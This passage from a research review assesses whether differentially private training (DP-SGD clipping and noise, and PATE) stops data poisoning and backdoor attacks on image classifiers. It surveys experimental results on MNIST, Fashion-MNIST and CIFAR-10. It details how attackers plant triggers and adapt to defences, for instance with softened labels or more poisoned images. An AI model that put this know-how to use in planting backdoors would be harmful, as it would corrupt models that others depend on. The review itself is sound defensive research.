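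Even at σ = 0.1, which offers no meaningful privacy, noise can therefore keep a network from learning rare examples when clipping can't. The best scores with 5% or 10% letters needed σ = 5 or 10. In this setup, σ = 5 gives an ε below 0.5, which is meaningful privacy. Unlike triggered digits, however, the letters have no wrong label, and they differ from the digits across the whole image.

Du and colleagues also tried the approach on logs from a Hadoop file system, software that stores data across many machines. The best earlier detector, DeepLog, had missed 619 abnormal sessions and raised 833 false alarms. Training the same kind of network with σ = 1 reduced the misses to 383 and the false alarms to 762. Private training took up to 80 times as long per epoch.

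*Amplifying Membership Exposure via Data Poisoning* (2022) provides some independent support for the high-loss effect. It studies attackers who add mislabelled examples so that a model reveals which records were in its training data. With DP-SGD, the training loss on those examples rose and the model's accuracy on them stayed no better than random guessing.

The method relies on the poisoned images having wrong labels. In a clean-label attack, a triggered 1 keeps the label 1, so a network that ignores the trigger has a low loss on it and the image won't appear near the top of the list. Badly written or accidentally mislabelled digits will appear there, causing some false alarms.

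### The theorem on outliers

Du and colleagues also proved a theorem about when private training leaves outliers with a high loss. They measure loss on a scale from 0 to 1. An example is an outlier if even the ideal model's loss on it exceeds the average by at least some amount *T*. A mislabelled 7 qualifies, because a perfect digit reader would give its recorded label a low score. The theorem guarantees that the outliers' loss still exceeds the average by *T* minus a penalty after private training on data that contains some of them.

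Noise raises the penalty by keeping the model away from the ideal one, but also lowers it by limiting what the model can learn from the outliers. Du and colleagues conclude that ε should be neither too large nor too small. The autoencoder results follow this pattern fairly well.

For the backdoor experiment, though, the bound is far too loose to be useful. With 60,000 images, 300 of them poisoned, and 95% confidence, the penalty exceeds the largest possible *T* unless ε is below about 0.0007. The networks in the experiment had an ε of about 21 or more. The theorem also assumes that private training approaches the ideal model's loss on every possible example as the data grow. Du and colleagues could only check this by experiment, and with ε below 0.0007 the noise would probably prevent the network from learning to read digits.

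## Clipping and noise tested separately

Du and colleagues stopped a backdoor on MNIST with clipping alone, which left nothing for the noise to do. Two later studies varied clipping and noise separately against other attacks: Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, and Jagielski and Oprea (2021), in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*

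In the main attacks, the attacker picks one test example and tries to make the model misclassify it without using a trigger. The results are still relevant to backdoors, because clipping limits a poisoned example's gradient regardless of the attacker's goal. But they are a better guide to how the number of poisoned examples affects an attack than to how often a trigger patch would succeed. To change the predicted label of an ordinary picture, the attacker has to outweigh the influence of clean training pictures that resemble it, whereas hardly any clean picture contains the trigger.

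### How poisoned gradients differ from clean ones

Hong and colleagues argue that every poisoning attack must work through the gradients, and that poisoned gradients tend to be larger than clean ones and point in different directions. They call any defence that reduces both differences gradient shaping, and they tested DP-SGD as an existing example. They did not calculate ε because they wanted settings that stop attacks with little loss of accuracy, whether or not those settings protect privacy.

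In one measurement with a real trigger, they started with a fully connected network already trained on clean Fashion-MNIST. They put a white square in the top left corner of copies of 1% of the images, labelled the copies "coat" and trained for another 20 epochs. The squares ranged from a single pixel to 14 × 14 pixels, a quarter of the image. In the early epochs, the poisoned gradients differed greatly in length from the clean ones, but the difference faded as the network learned the patch. By the end, the two kinds of gradient were roughly at right angles, with a cosine similarity near zero.

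This limits what clipping can do against a backdoor. Clipping can shorten the poisoned gradients only while they are long, when the network is still learning the patch. If clipping slows that learning, the gradients stay long for more epochs and the poisoned images keep moving the weights toward the backdoor. Clean images whose gradients are at right angles to the poisoned ones don't counteract this. So clipping may only delay a backdoor, and the network could still learn it in a longer training run.

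The measurement probably exaggerates the early difference, because the network had already learned the clean images, so their gradients were short from the start. In a network trained from scratch, the clean gradients are long at first too. Hong and colleagues didn't test DP-SGD against the patch, so they have no attack success rate for it.

The result was different when coats were overlaid on 100 images of dresses and the label "dress" was kept. The poisoned gradients were longer than the clean ones and pointed partly against them, so in this case the clean images do counteract the poisoning.

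### One poisoned example

For the main test, Hong and colleagues used an attack that can succeed with a single added example. The attacker, who knows all the network's parameters, takes an example from a different class than the chosen target and changes it slightly until the network's internal representations of the two are nearly the same. The added example keeps its correct label. When the victim retrains the network, the boundary between the classes shifts to fit the added example, and the network may then assign the target to that example's class.

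They counted the attack as a success if any of up to 100 candidate examples worked at any epoch of the retraining, as long as accuracy fell by no more than 5%. This criterion favors the attacker. The accuracy losses below are relative, so a 48% loss would lower a network's accuracy from 60% to about 31%. Purchase-100 is a dataset of shopping records in 100 classes.

| Data and model | Clipping and noise | Attack success rate | Relative loss of accuracy |
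|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100, logistic regression | None | 46.58% | none |
| Purchase-100, logistic regression | *C* = 0.1, no noise | 9.33% | under 10% |
| Purchase-100, logistic regression | *C* = 4, σ = 0.01 | 8.97% | under 10% |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected network | *C* = 1, no noise | 1.33% | 4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected network | *C* = 2, σ = 0.8 | 0% | under 10% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | None | 50% | none |
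| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | *C* = 0.1, no noise | 21% | 48% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | σ = 0.4 | 21.21% | 15% |

On Fashion-MNIST, clipping accounted for nearly all of the drop in the attack's success rate and reduced accuracy only slightly. On CIFAR-10, clipping cut the success rate by more than half, but the network also lost almost half its accuracy. The noisy CIFAR-10 run had the same success rate and lost much less accuracy. It presumably used a looser clipping norm, since adding noise is unlikely to restore accuracy lost by clipping at 0.1. Without a noise-free run at that norm, there's no way to tell how much the noise contributed.

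Another result from Hong and colleagues suggests that limiting the poisoned gradient isn't the whole explanation. They trained the Purchase-100 model on clean data with clipping and very slight noise, then retrained it on poisoned data with neither, so no poisoned gradients were clipped. The attack succeeded against 13 of 78 targets (16.67%), compared with 34 of 73 for a model that had never had private training. They suggest that the privately trained model was more confident near its class boundaries, so the attacker had to move the parameters further. A network trained from scratch on poisoned images isn't first trained on clean data, so this part of the protection may not carry over to the usual backdoor.

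### Several poisoned examples that agree

Clipping did much worse when the attacker could add more than one record. On Purchase-100 with logistic regression, the attack succeeded at least 94.67% of the time at every clipping norm *C*. Lowering *C* from 8 to 0.1 only raised the average number of poisoned records a successful attack needed from 1.08 to 5.43, with a relative accuracy loss of about 1%. In a separate comparison, attacks on ordinary retraining needed 1.79 records on average, so the increase from clipping may be closer to threefold than fivefold.

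Clipped gradients that point the same way still add up, so an attacker can offset clipping by adding more poisoned records. Tighter clipping can't keep increasing the number needed, because once *C* is below the length of nearly every gradient in the batch, lowering it further shrinks the clean and poisoned gradients in the same proportion, much like lowering the learning rate. Hong and colleagues found that the number of poisoned records needed levelled off below *C* = 0.1, while the accuracy loss began to grow.

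They also tested two attacks meant to lower overall accuracy, using a classifier that separates dresses from coats. The first added randomly chosen images with the wrong label, equal in number to 40% of the clean data. Clipping at 4 reduced the relative accuracy loss from 2.8% to 1.1%, and adding noise increased it. The second attack also added 4,320 images, but 3,970 were copies of one coat image and 350 were copies of two dress images. Clipping at 2 increased the loss from this attack from 17.8% to 21.7%.

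Copies of an image have identical gradients, while the gradients of randomly mislabelled images point in many directions and partly cancel out. Backdoor images fall between these two cases because they share a trigger but vary in clothing or handwriting. Hong and colleagues call the attack that uses copies unrealistic, and anyone who looked at the data would notice thousands of copies.

Hong and colleagues reason that noise pushes the poisoned gradients out of alignment, and that the attacker needs many more records to average it out. With *C* = 4 and σ = 0.4, the attack success rate on logistic regression fell to 7.14%, and successful attacks needed 27.5 records on average, but the model lost 74.8% of its accuracy. With σ = 1, the success rate on a small neural network fell to zero, but the network lost 61.2% of its accuracy.

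A rough calculation suggests that the noise ruined the model before it hid the poison. Retraining on 10,000 records in batches of 100 for 50 epochs takes 5,000 steps. One poisoned record is used in 50 of them and can contribute up to 50*C* in total. Noise at σ = 0.4 accumulates to about 28*C* along the same direction, which two or three poisoned records with similar gradients could easily outweigh. But training adds noise to all of the model's roughly 10,100 parameters, so the noise in each step has a total length of about 40*C*. All 100 records together can contribute at most 100*C* per step, and much less when their gradients are short or point in different directions. The drop to 7.14% is therefore weak evidence that noise specifically suppresses the influence of poisoned records.

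Hong and colleagues suggest reducing the noise as the gradients shrink during training. This might preserve accuracy, but the privacy guarantee would no longer hold.

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) found the same trade-off with images. Its attack makes small changes to training images and leaves their labels correct. It chooses the changes so that the images' combined gradient points in the direction that would teach the network the wrong label for one chosen picture. The attack optimises only the direction, which clipping each gradient doesn't change. With 1% of CIFAR-10 altered, it succeeded 90% of the time against an undefended ResNet-18. Getting the success rate below 15% with private training lowered accuracy by over 20%.

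### Vulnerability and friendly fire

Jagielski and Oprea compared a private model with an ordinary one to examine whether someone worried about poisoning should choose private training at all. Ma and colleagues' theorem can't settle this question because it compares private models only with one another.

Their attacker picks a test digit and replaces five training examples with copies of it that carry the wrong label. Let *L* be the average loss on that digit with its correct label. They define vulnerability as

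*V* = (*L*[defended, poisoned] − *L*[ordinary, clean]) / (*L*[ordinary, poisoned] − *L*[ordinary, clean]).

A value of 0 means the defence brings the loss back to what ordinary training would have given without the attack. A value of 1 means the defence is no better than ordinary training, and a higher value means it is worse. Friendly fire is the harm a defence does elsewhere, measured as the probability that it raises the loss on a given example by more than a threshold *T* in models trained without poison.

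One experiment isolated the effect of privacy by using objective perturbation, an older differentially private method for logistic regression, to separate the MNIST digits 3 and 5. The method adds one random linear term to the training loss and then finds the parameters that minimise the total. It does not clip gradients or add noise at each step, and it approaches ordinary training as ε grows.

| ε | Accuracy | Median vulnerability | Middle half of the vulnerability values | Median friendly fire (*T* = 0.1) |
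|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.2% | 9.23 | 7.07 to 41.87 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 94.9% | 16.52 | 9.14 to 57.76 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 91.4% | 27.28 | 10.41 to 88.02 | 0.37 |

Stronger privacy made both measures worse. Jagielski and Oprea also found that the digits easiest to poison are the ones private models most often get wrong anyway, with a correlation of −0.83 between poisoning damage and the private models' accuracy.

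They then trained logistic regression on the same two digits by gradient descent with clipping and no noise. Without clipping, its accuracy was 95.7%.

| Clipping norm *C* | Accuracy | Median vulnerability | Cases in which clipping beat ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 95.3% | 0.94 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 94.7% | 0.24 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 93.0% | 1.95 | 45% |
| 0.05 | 88.0% | 5.67 | under 25% |

They conclude that differential privacy itself isn't a defence, and that the successes of DP-SGD probably come from the robustness of clipping.

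### Is privacy as such no defence?

The vulnerability measure makes private training look worse at resisting poison than it is, because it also counts the accuracy lost to privacy. Suppose poisoning raises the loss on a digit from 0.01 to 0.03 under ordinary training and from 0.20 to 0.21 under private training. The vulnerability is then (0.21 − 0.01)/(0.03 − 0.01) = 10, although the poison raised the private model's loss by only half as much. Five poisoned digits have little effect on an ordinary model trained on thousands, so the denominator is small and any accuracy lost to privacy inflates the result. The friendly-fire figures show that privacy reduced accuracy substantially even without poison.

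Jagielski and Oprea anticipate part of this objection. They write that if a model misclassifies a digit, it doesn't matter whether poisoning or privacy was the cause. That is reasonable for their task, where a 3 can only be mistaken for a 5 and every mistake helps the attacker. It is less convincing for a backdoor in a ten-class network, where noise can make the model choose any of nine wrong labels, and most of those mistakes don't help an attacker who wants a particular label.

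The evidence that clipping helps is also weak. The clipping experiment used only 20 target digits, and clipping beat ordinary training on 9, 12 and 10 of them at the three larger norms. If clipping made no difference, random variation between runs would give about 10. The median at *C* = 0.2 suggests that clipping helps, but at *C* = 0.1 the typical digit was more vulnerable with clipping than without it.

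Slow learning is a likely reason for the poor results at small norms. In logistic regression, the gradient for an image scaled to length 1, as these were, is about as long as the probability the model gives to the label that wasn't recorded. At *C* = 0.4, clipping affects only images whose recorded label gets less than 60%, which includes most mislabelled copies. At *C* = 0.05, it affects every image whose recorded label gets less than 95%. That includes all images at the start of training, when the model gives both labels about 50%. The model then learns slowly from every image, and 20 epochs may not have been enough. The friendly-fire results don't quite fit this explanation, though, since the median was no higher than 0.03 at any norm, even with *T* lowered to 0.01.

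Objective perturbation is also a poor stand-in for DP-SGD because it has no clipping and adds noise only once. The two experiments have different baselines, since the ordinary model had an accuracy of 100% in the first and 95.7% in the second. Jagielski and Oprea acknowledge that private training may affect neural networks differently, and that Du and colleagues' results with larger models need an explanation.

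Jagielski and Oprea's experiment refutes the general claim that a private model must resist poisoning better than an ordinary one. Two procedures with the same ε can behave very differently under attack. The guarantee can still be useful. The DP-SGD certificates in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* come from the privacy analysis and would not exist without noise. Jagielski and Oprea also consider Ma and colleagues' theorem useful when someone has to train privately for other reasons.

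Clipping without noise can also support a different kind of proof. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of parameter bounds as *Abstract Gradient Training*. The method needs clipping if the attacker can add arbitrary examples, because one unclipped example could move the parameters without limit. The bounds widen at every step because parameters that have already shifted also change the gradients of the clean images. In an MNIST test where the only poisoning was wrong labels, these certificates were never stronger than those obtained by training many networks on separate parts of the training set.

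### Later comparisons

Researchers still disagree about whether clipping or noise matters more. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) cites earlier work as showing that noise is the main factor in DP-SGD's resistance to poisoning, the opposite of Jagielski and Oprea's conclusion. Part of the disagreement may come from not separating poisoned examples that agree with each other from those that don't.

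Clipping works well against scattered errors. In *Understanding Clipping In Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026), which studies training that estimates gradients from changes in the loss, clipping without privacy noise made training more robust to random wrong labels until about half the labels were wrong. Past that point, it also clipped correctly labelled examples. However, *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning* (2024) describes an earlier theoretical analysis of linear models, in which outliers still influence training after the parameter gradients are clipped. A clipped outlier contributes a gradient of size *C*, the clipping threshold, however badly the model fits it. A more robust rule would reduce that contribution as the fit gets worse.

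The closest parallel to many agreeing poisoned images is repeated text that language models memorise. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) compares clipping alone with DP-SGD in matched runs on four models. With clipping alone, some models needed more repetitions before an outsider could extract the text, but clipping didn't consistently prevent extraction of the most repeated passages. With noise at ε = 5, extraction failed at every repetition count tested, but the models lost more of their usefulness. Copies of a passage add up in training much as poisoned images do, so this is fairly good evidence that noise can give protection that clipping alone can't, although repeated text isn't a backdoor.

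Clipping and noise also interact, so their separate effects can't simply be added. *Inference and Interference* (2023) examines their effect on accuracy. Noise alone did little harm, because the network's larger gradients corrected the errors it introduced. Clipping slowed training, and when it was combined with noise, the network could no longer recover from the noise. By the same reasoning, noise without clipping would probably do little against a poisoned image, whose large gradient could overcome it.

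Experiments in federated learning, where participants train on their own data and send in updates, tested clipping and noise together against actual backdoors. In this setting, clipping applies to a participant's whole update. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) found that clipping limited the attacks considerably and a little noise helped further. When *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated the approach, backdoor accuracy in one test was 26% with clipping alone and 14% with noise added, but the noise was too weak for meaningful privacy. In *SparseFed* (2021), strict clipping with noise mostly stopped a stronger attack but lowered test accuracy by 20%, again without any real privacy guarantee.

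For backdoors in a centrally trained image classifier, the evidence still favours clipping against ordinary attacks. Jagielski and colleagues found that a standard backdoor on Fashion-MNIST did poorly under clipping without noise. Razmi and colleagues varied σ and *C* separately against a patch and report that the result also depends on the optimiser and the learning rate. Attackers can also adapt, as Ali, Nepal and colleagues (2020) did in *HaS-Nets* by giving triggered images softened labels, such as 40% for the target class with the rest spread over the other classes. These labels produce shorter gradients, and the attack succeeded 63.73% of the time against gradient shaping.

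## CIFAR-10 networks in which the backdoor survived private training

On CIFAR-10, a patch backdoor has survived DP-SGD in networks that lost about a third of their accuracy. The clearest case comes from *MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022), which tested whether its detector for backdoors in trained networks still works after private training, not whether DP-SGD works as a defence.

The attack added 500 triggered images to CIFAR-10, a poisoning rate of about 1%. The trigger was a 3 × 3 patch of random pixels, and the images carrying it came from nine classes but were labelled as the tenth. With ordinary training, clean accuracy averaged 91.59% and the attack succeeded 99.92% of the time. Five networks trained by DP-SGD with σ = 0.1 and a clipping norm of 2 had a clean accuracy of 58.06%, and the attack still succeeded 87.61% of the time.

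Wang and colleagues deliberately kept the noise this low because more noise made attack success drop severely, so their result shows only that DP-SGD can fail at this one setting. The privacy was also nominal, with ε above 4,000 if the private runs used the same batches of 128 images and 60 epochs as the ordinary ones.

The detector gives separate evidence that these networks had learned the trigger. For each class, it starts from random pixels and searches for an image that gives that class the largest possible lead over all the others. A backdoor's target class usually has an abnormally large maximum lead. Private training shrank every class's maximum lead, but the target class still stood out in all five networks.

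### Raising the noise step by step

Most of the CIFAR-10 evidence comes from papers that propose other defences, which often include DP-SGD for comparison but are mainly meant to promote their own methods. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) treats DP-SGD as one of two representative methods for training safely on poisoned data.

The most useful experiment is in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2022). They poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10 with a 2 × 2 square and a single target label, then trained a ResNet-18 with a clipping norm of 1 at nine noise levels. They also tried two less visible triggers, a faint Hello Kitty picture and WaNet. The table shows results for six of the nine noise levels.

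| σ | Clean accuracy, patch attack | Success, 2 × 2 patch | Success, Hello Kitty | Success, WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clipping only) | 89.78% | 100% | 92.64% | 87.06% |
| 0.05 | 81.04% | 100% | 81.03% | 80.59% |
| 0.1 | 69.77% | 100% | 72.47% | 72.75% |
| 0.3 | 52.48% | 99.99% | 20.68% | 39.78% |
| 0.5 | 44.24% | 14.56% | 14.19% | 39.11% |
| 1 | 35.16% | 32.27% | 29.24% | 39.75% |

Clipping alone did not weaken the patch backdoor, whereas Du and colleagues found that clipping at the same norm was enough to stop the backdoor on MNIST. Both triggers covered four pixels and both attacks poisoned 5% of the data, so neither trigger size nor poisoning rate can explain the difference. The dataset, the network and the labelling rule all differed.

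The patch then kept working at every increase in noise up to σ = 0.3, by which point clean accuracy had fallen from 94.92% without any defence to 52.48%. For their main comparison, Huang and colleagues chose the noise level with the largest gap between clean accuracy and attack success. For the patch that was σ = 0.5, so their main table lists DP-SGD at 44.24% accuracy and 14.56% attack success. That table alone shows DP-SGD stopping the patch but greatly reducing accuracy. The full results are worse for DP-SGD, because the network lost more than 42 percentage points of accuracy while the patch still worked.

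Above σ = 0.5 the patch's success rate rises again, but probably not because the backdoor is getting stronger. A network that is right only 35% of the time may choose some classes too often, including the target. Huang and colleagues don't give success rates for private networks trained on clean data, so it's also hard to say how much of the remaining 14.56% is due to the backdoor.

Noise was much more effective against the backdoor when fewer images were poisoned. Huang and colleagues tested a clean-label attack that obscures the true content of target-class images with small pixel changes, then adds the patch. When 0.6% of the training set (about 300 images) was poisoned, the attack succeeded 88.79% of the time with clipping and no noise. At σ = 0.05 the success rate fell to 4.30%, while clean accuracy fell only from 89.69% to 82.25%. When 2.5% was poisoned, the attack succeeded 99.42%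 of the time at the same noise level.

This is some of the best evidence that noise can stop a backdoor that clipping can't, with a tolerable loss of accuracy. But the attacker overcame the noise by poisoning about four times as many images. The exact threshold also looks erratic. At σ = 0.1 and 2.5% poisoning, the attack succeeded 80.32% of the time with smaller pixel changes and 9.06% with larger ones, although larger changes should help the attacker.

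### Lower accuracy doesn't explain the failures

Two other defence papers report DP-SGD results on CIFAR-10. *Training with More Confidence* (2022) proposes NONE, a training method meant to prevent both planted backdoors and ones that arise naturally from clean data. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (2023) repeatedly sorts the training images into trusted and suspect pools during training. In the second paper, DP-SGD at a noise level of 0.05 gave 79.2% clean accuracy and 99.8% attack success, apparently for a BadNets patch.

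The results from all four papers include eight cases with a clean accuracy between 52% and 59%:

| Source | σ | Attack | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MM-BD* | 0.1 | Patch, one target label | 58.06% | 87.61% |
| *Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* | 0.2 | Patch (apparently) | 55.9% | 10.9% |
| *Training with More Confidence* | not stated | Patch, one target label | 52.29% | 99.99% |
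| *Training with More Confidence* | not stated | Patch, shifted labels | 52.19% | 12.17% |
| *Training with More Confidence* | not stated | Clean-label | 54.00% | 11.00% |
| Huang and colleagues | 0.3 | Patch, one target label | 52.48% | 99.99% |
| Huang and colleagues | 0.3 | Hello Kitty | 53.05% | 20.68% |
| Huang and colleagues | 0.3 | Clean-label, 2.5% poisoned | 53.16% | 69.04% |

*Training with More Confidence* states its DP-SGD settings only for a separate test on natural backdoors, where it used *C* = 4 with σ = 0.1 and *C* = 1 with σ = 0.5. Hong and colleagues had used the first pair against attacks with very few poisoned examples, so it may not have suited an attack with hundreds.

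These networks had similarly low accuracy on their ordinary task, but attack success ranged from 11% to nearly 100%. Low accuracy is therefore not enough to stop a backdoor, and it isn't a reliable sign that private training has stopped one.

The two patch results from *Training with More Confidence* support the suspicion that shifted labels helped DP-SGD in the 2019 MNIST experiment. Accuracy was almost identical in the two cases, but the attack succeeded 99.99% of the time with one target label and 12.17% of the time with shifted labels. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because a network that recognises only about half the objects can't shift many more than half the labels correctly, but 12.17% is still well below half.

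### Why a patch can outlast a cat

A network can lose so much accuracy and still keep the backdoor because the patch is far easier to learn than a real class. Wang and colleagues point out that the features of a real class vary a great deal. Birds can be of different species, for example, and the same object looks different from another angle or in another light. The trigger is the same in every poisoned image. In a toy example with three classes of 500 points each, they needed only ten poisoned points for a 92% success rate.

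Noise makes this difference matter more. ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, and DP-SGD adds noise to all of them. At σ = 0.3, the noise in one step has a total length of about 1,000*C*, which is enough to damage the network badly, while 128 clipped gradients can add up to at most 128*C*. But along any single direction the noise is only about 0.3*C*. Huang and colleagues' batches contained about six poisoned images on average, and if their clipped gradients all pointed in the trigger's direction, their sum could be as large as 6*C*.

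Few features of a cat push the network's weights in one direction as often as the patch does. If 50 training images show a cat curled up on a sofa, they push in their shared direction one-fiftieth as often as 2,500 images with the same patch. As the noise grows, the network should therefore stop learning to recognize cats on sofas long before it stops learning the patch.

There is also a reason why a weakened trigger may still be strong enough. Wang and colleagues show it for a linear classifier trained until every image's recorded label leads all others by at least τ. Let *g*ₛ and *g*ₜ be the scores for the true class and the target class, *x* a clean image and *v* the trigger. Then

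*g*ₛ(*x*) − *g*ₜ(*x*) ≥ τ, and *g*ₜ(*x* + *v*) − *g*ₛ(*x* + *v*) ≥ τ.

Adding the two cancels the image and leaves

*g*ₜ(*v*) − *g*ₛ(*v*) ≥ 2τ.

The trigger has to cancel the true class's lead and then build an equal lead for the target, so it contributes at least twice the minimum lead. If private training halves every score, it halves both the trigger's contribution and the lead the trigger has to overcome, so the triggered image still gets the target label. This fits the five private networks, where every class's lead shrank and the attack mostly kept working. If noise damages the class features more than it damages the trigger, the attack becomes easier.

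Razmi and colleagues offer a similar explanation for one of their own results. They suspect that a network trained with a small learning rate, high noise and tight clipping can hardly learn what normal images look like, but still retains the repetitive, striking trigger. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly, for example by varying how much the trigger differs between poisoned images while keeping everything else in DP-SGD fixed.

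A backdoor with a fixed trigger doesn't always survive, either. The Hello Kitty trigger was the same in every poisoned image, but its backdoor weakened well before the patch's did, presumably because the image was so faint. Huang and colleagues found the reverse on a 30-class subset of ImageNet, where the fainter trigger survived more noise. The success rate of an Apple logo in one part of the picture dropped from 97.01% with clipping alone to 25.40% at σ = 0.1. A faint random pattern over the whole picture still succeeded 82.23% of the time at σ = 1, when clean accuracy was 22.27%. So the simplicity of the trigger matters, but it doesn't predict which of two fixed patterns will survive.

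### Private CIFAR-10 networks are much better now

The private networks in these comparisons performed poorly even by the standards of private training. For Huang and colleagues' batches of 128 images and 200 epochs, a standard privacy accountant gives an ε in the hundreds at σ = 0.3, about 35 at σ = 0.5 and about 4.5 at σ = 1. Their network at σ = 1 was 35.16% accurate. The from-scratch DP-SGD results cited earlier from *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* include 56.4% accuracy at ε = 1, which nearly matches the *MM-BD* networks with a privacy budget thousands of times smaller, and 81.4% at ε = 8, which far exceeds them.

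Much of the improvement comes from larger batches and averaging each image's gradient over several altered copies before clipping. Researchers now usually fix the privacy budget first and tune the other settings. *DP-MicroAdam* (2025), for example, sets ε = 8 and trains at each noise level until the budget runs out. The defence papers instead set a noise level, generally without calculating how much privacy it gave.

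*End-to-End Differential Privacy* also reports a new method with 82.96% accuracy at ε = 1. Its guarantee covers only the images, not their labels, so it would not fully cover a mislabelled poisoned image. Pretraining on public photographs can also raise accuracy, because they use none of the privacy budget.

There seems to be no published test of an ordinary patch backdoor on a CIFAR-10 network trained from scratch with one of these newer recipes at ε = 8 or below. Razmi and colleagues attacked private classifiers built on frozen pretrained features, not networks trained from scratch. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* retrained an ImageNet network privately, but did so to calculate certificates. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) planted 5,000 artificial examples in modern private training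 runs to estimate the true ε from how well an observer can tell which examples were included. This doesn't show whether a backdoor trigger would work.

The older results don't settle whether a backdoor would survive modern private training. *Reliable Estimation* used batches of 4,096 images and 2,500 steps, for which σ of about 3 gives an ε close to 8. Each image then enters about 205 batches, almost the same as in Huang and colleagues' runs. Relative to batch size, the noise in each step is about the same as in their runs at σ = 0.1, where the patch worked every time. Over the whole run, though, the noise along any one direction adds up to about 150*C*, which is closer to their 140*C* at σ = 0.5, where the patch mostly failed. Clean accuracy seems to depend more on the noise in each step, since modern networks at ε = 8 are right about 80% of the time rather than 44%. If the same is true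 of backdoors, a patch in 5% of the images would probably survive.

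## DP-SGD, PATE and label privacy compared on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Razmi and colleagues tested four training methods from the privacy literature against the same patch backdoor. All four could stop it when the attacker poisoned 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. With 2,500 poisoned images the attack often still worked, and the best defence was PATE with its privacy noise switched off. The private networks were far more accurate than those in the earlier CIFAR-10 comparisons, mainly because they started from pretrained features.

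### The attack and the networks

Razmi and colleagues picked a base class and a target class at random. They took half of the base class's training images, put a 4 × 4 patch in the bottom right corner of each and changed its label to the target class. This poisoned 2,500 images on CIFAR-10, or 5% of the training set, and between about 2,700 and 3,400 on MNIST, depending on the digit. They measured attack success only on patched test images from the base class.

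The MNIST model was a small network with two convolutional layers, trained from scratch. The CIFAR-10 model was a ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet, with its layers frozen and only two new layers trained on top. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 100% of the time on MNIST, where clean accuracy was 98.92%, and 98.1% of the time on CIFAR-10, where clean accuracy was 91.24%.

The fixed layers also reduce the total noise, because DP-SGD adds noise only to the parameters it trains. Here these number about 527,000, compared with about 11 million in the ResNet-18 networks that Huang and colleagues trained from scratch. For the same σ and *C*, the norm of the noise vector in each step is therefore less than a quarter as large.

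### DP-SGD depends on the optimiser

On CIFAR-10, Razmi and colleagues varied σ with the clipping norm *C* fixed at 1.2, then varied *C* with σ fixed at 5.6. They ran both tests with plain gradient descent at learning rates of 0.1 and 0.01, and with RMSProp, which rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients.

More noise lowered both clean accuracy and attack success, and how quickly they fell depended on the optimiser. Plain gradient descent weakened the backdoor more than RMSProp did, but it also reduced accuracy slightly more.

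As the clipping norm *C* varied, accuracy and attack success each rose in some parts of the range tested and fell in others. With plain gradient descent at the slower learning rate, a small *C* left the backdoor in place. A very small *C* acts much like a low learning rate, so the two together may leave the network barely trained after 50 epochs. RMSProp largely cancels the effect of a small *C* by rescaling the steps.

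Razmi and colleagues suspect that the patch outlasted the features of ordinary images in this network. The network may also simply have chosen the target class too often, with or without the patch. They don't report the share of *unpatched* base-class images that the network assigns to the target class, which would help settle this.

Razmi and colleagues conclude that differences in σ, *C* and training settings contributed to the disagreement among earlier studies of DP-SGD. That is plausible, so their own settings matter too, but their 2023 preprint describes them inconsistently. It lists plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 and *C* = 2 as the best choice for DP-SGD, while its table of training settings gives RMSProp with a learning rate of 0.001. The 2024 version also gives RMSProp at 0.001 and omits the list of best choices. It is therefore unclear which optimiser produced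 the DP-SGD results in the comparisons below.

### How PATE works

*Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (Papernot, Abadi and colleagues, 2016) introduced PATE. Razmi and colleagues used the improved version from *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (Papernot, Song and colleagues, 2018).

1. Split the private training data into separate parts and train one network, called a teacher, on each part.
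2. Show every teacher an unlabelled public image and count their votes for each class.
3. Add Gaussian noise of size σ₁ to the counts. If the highest noisy count is below a threshold, discard the image.
4. Otherwise, add fresh noise of size σ₂ to the original counts and label the image with the class that now has the most votes.
5. Train a new network, the student, on the images labelled in this way, and release only the student.

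Each private example reaches only one teacher, so it can change at most one vote on any public image, and the noise hides a change of that size. Every label the student receives uses up some of the privacy budget. At one noise level, a simple calculation in the 2016 paper gives an ε of about 5.8 for 100 labels and 26 for 1,000. A more careful analysis by Papernot and colleagues gives lower figures, because a label reveals very little about any one example when nearly all the teachers agree. Their MNIST student was 98% accurate at ε = 2.04.

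For CIFAR-10, Razmi and colleagues set aside 10,000 training images as the public set and divided the other 40,000 among 200 teachers. If the split was random, each teacher got about 200 images, ten of them poisoned, and about 500 more poisoned images ended up in the public set. The public images' original labels are discarded, so the student learns the backdoor only if the teachers assign the patched images to the target class. If the public images came from a source the attacker couldn't reach, the student would never train on a patched image.

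### Teachers, labels and the voting threshold

Using more teachers lowered both accuracy and attack success, because each teacher had fewer images to learn from. Giving the student fewer labels also lowered both.

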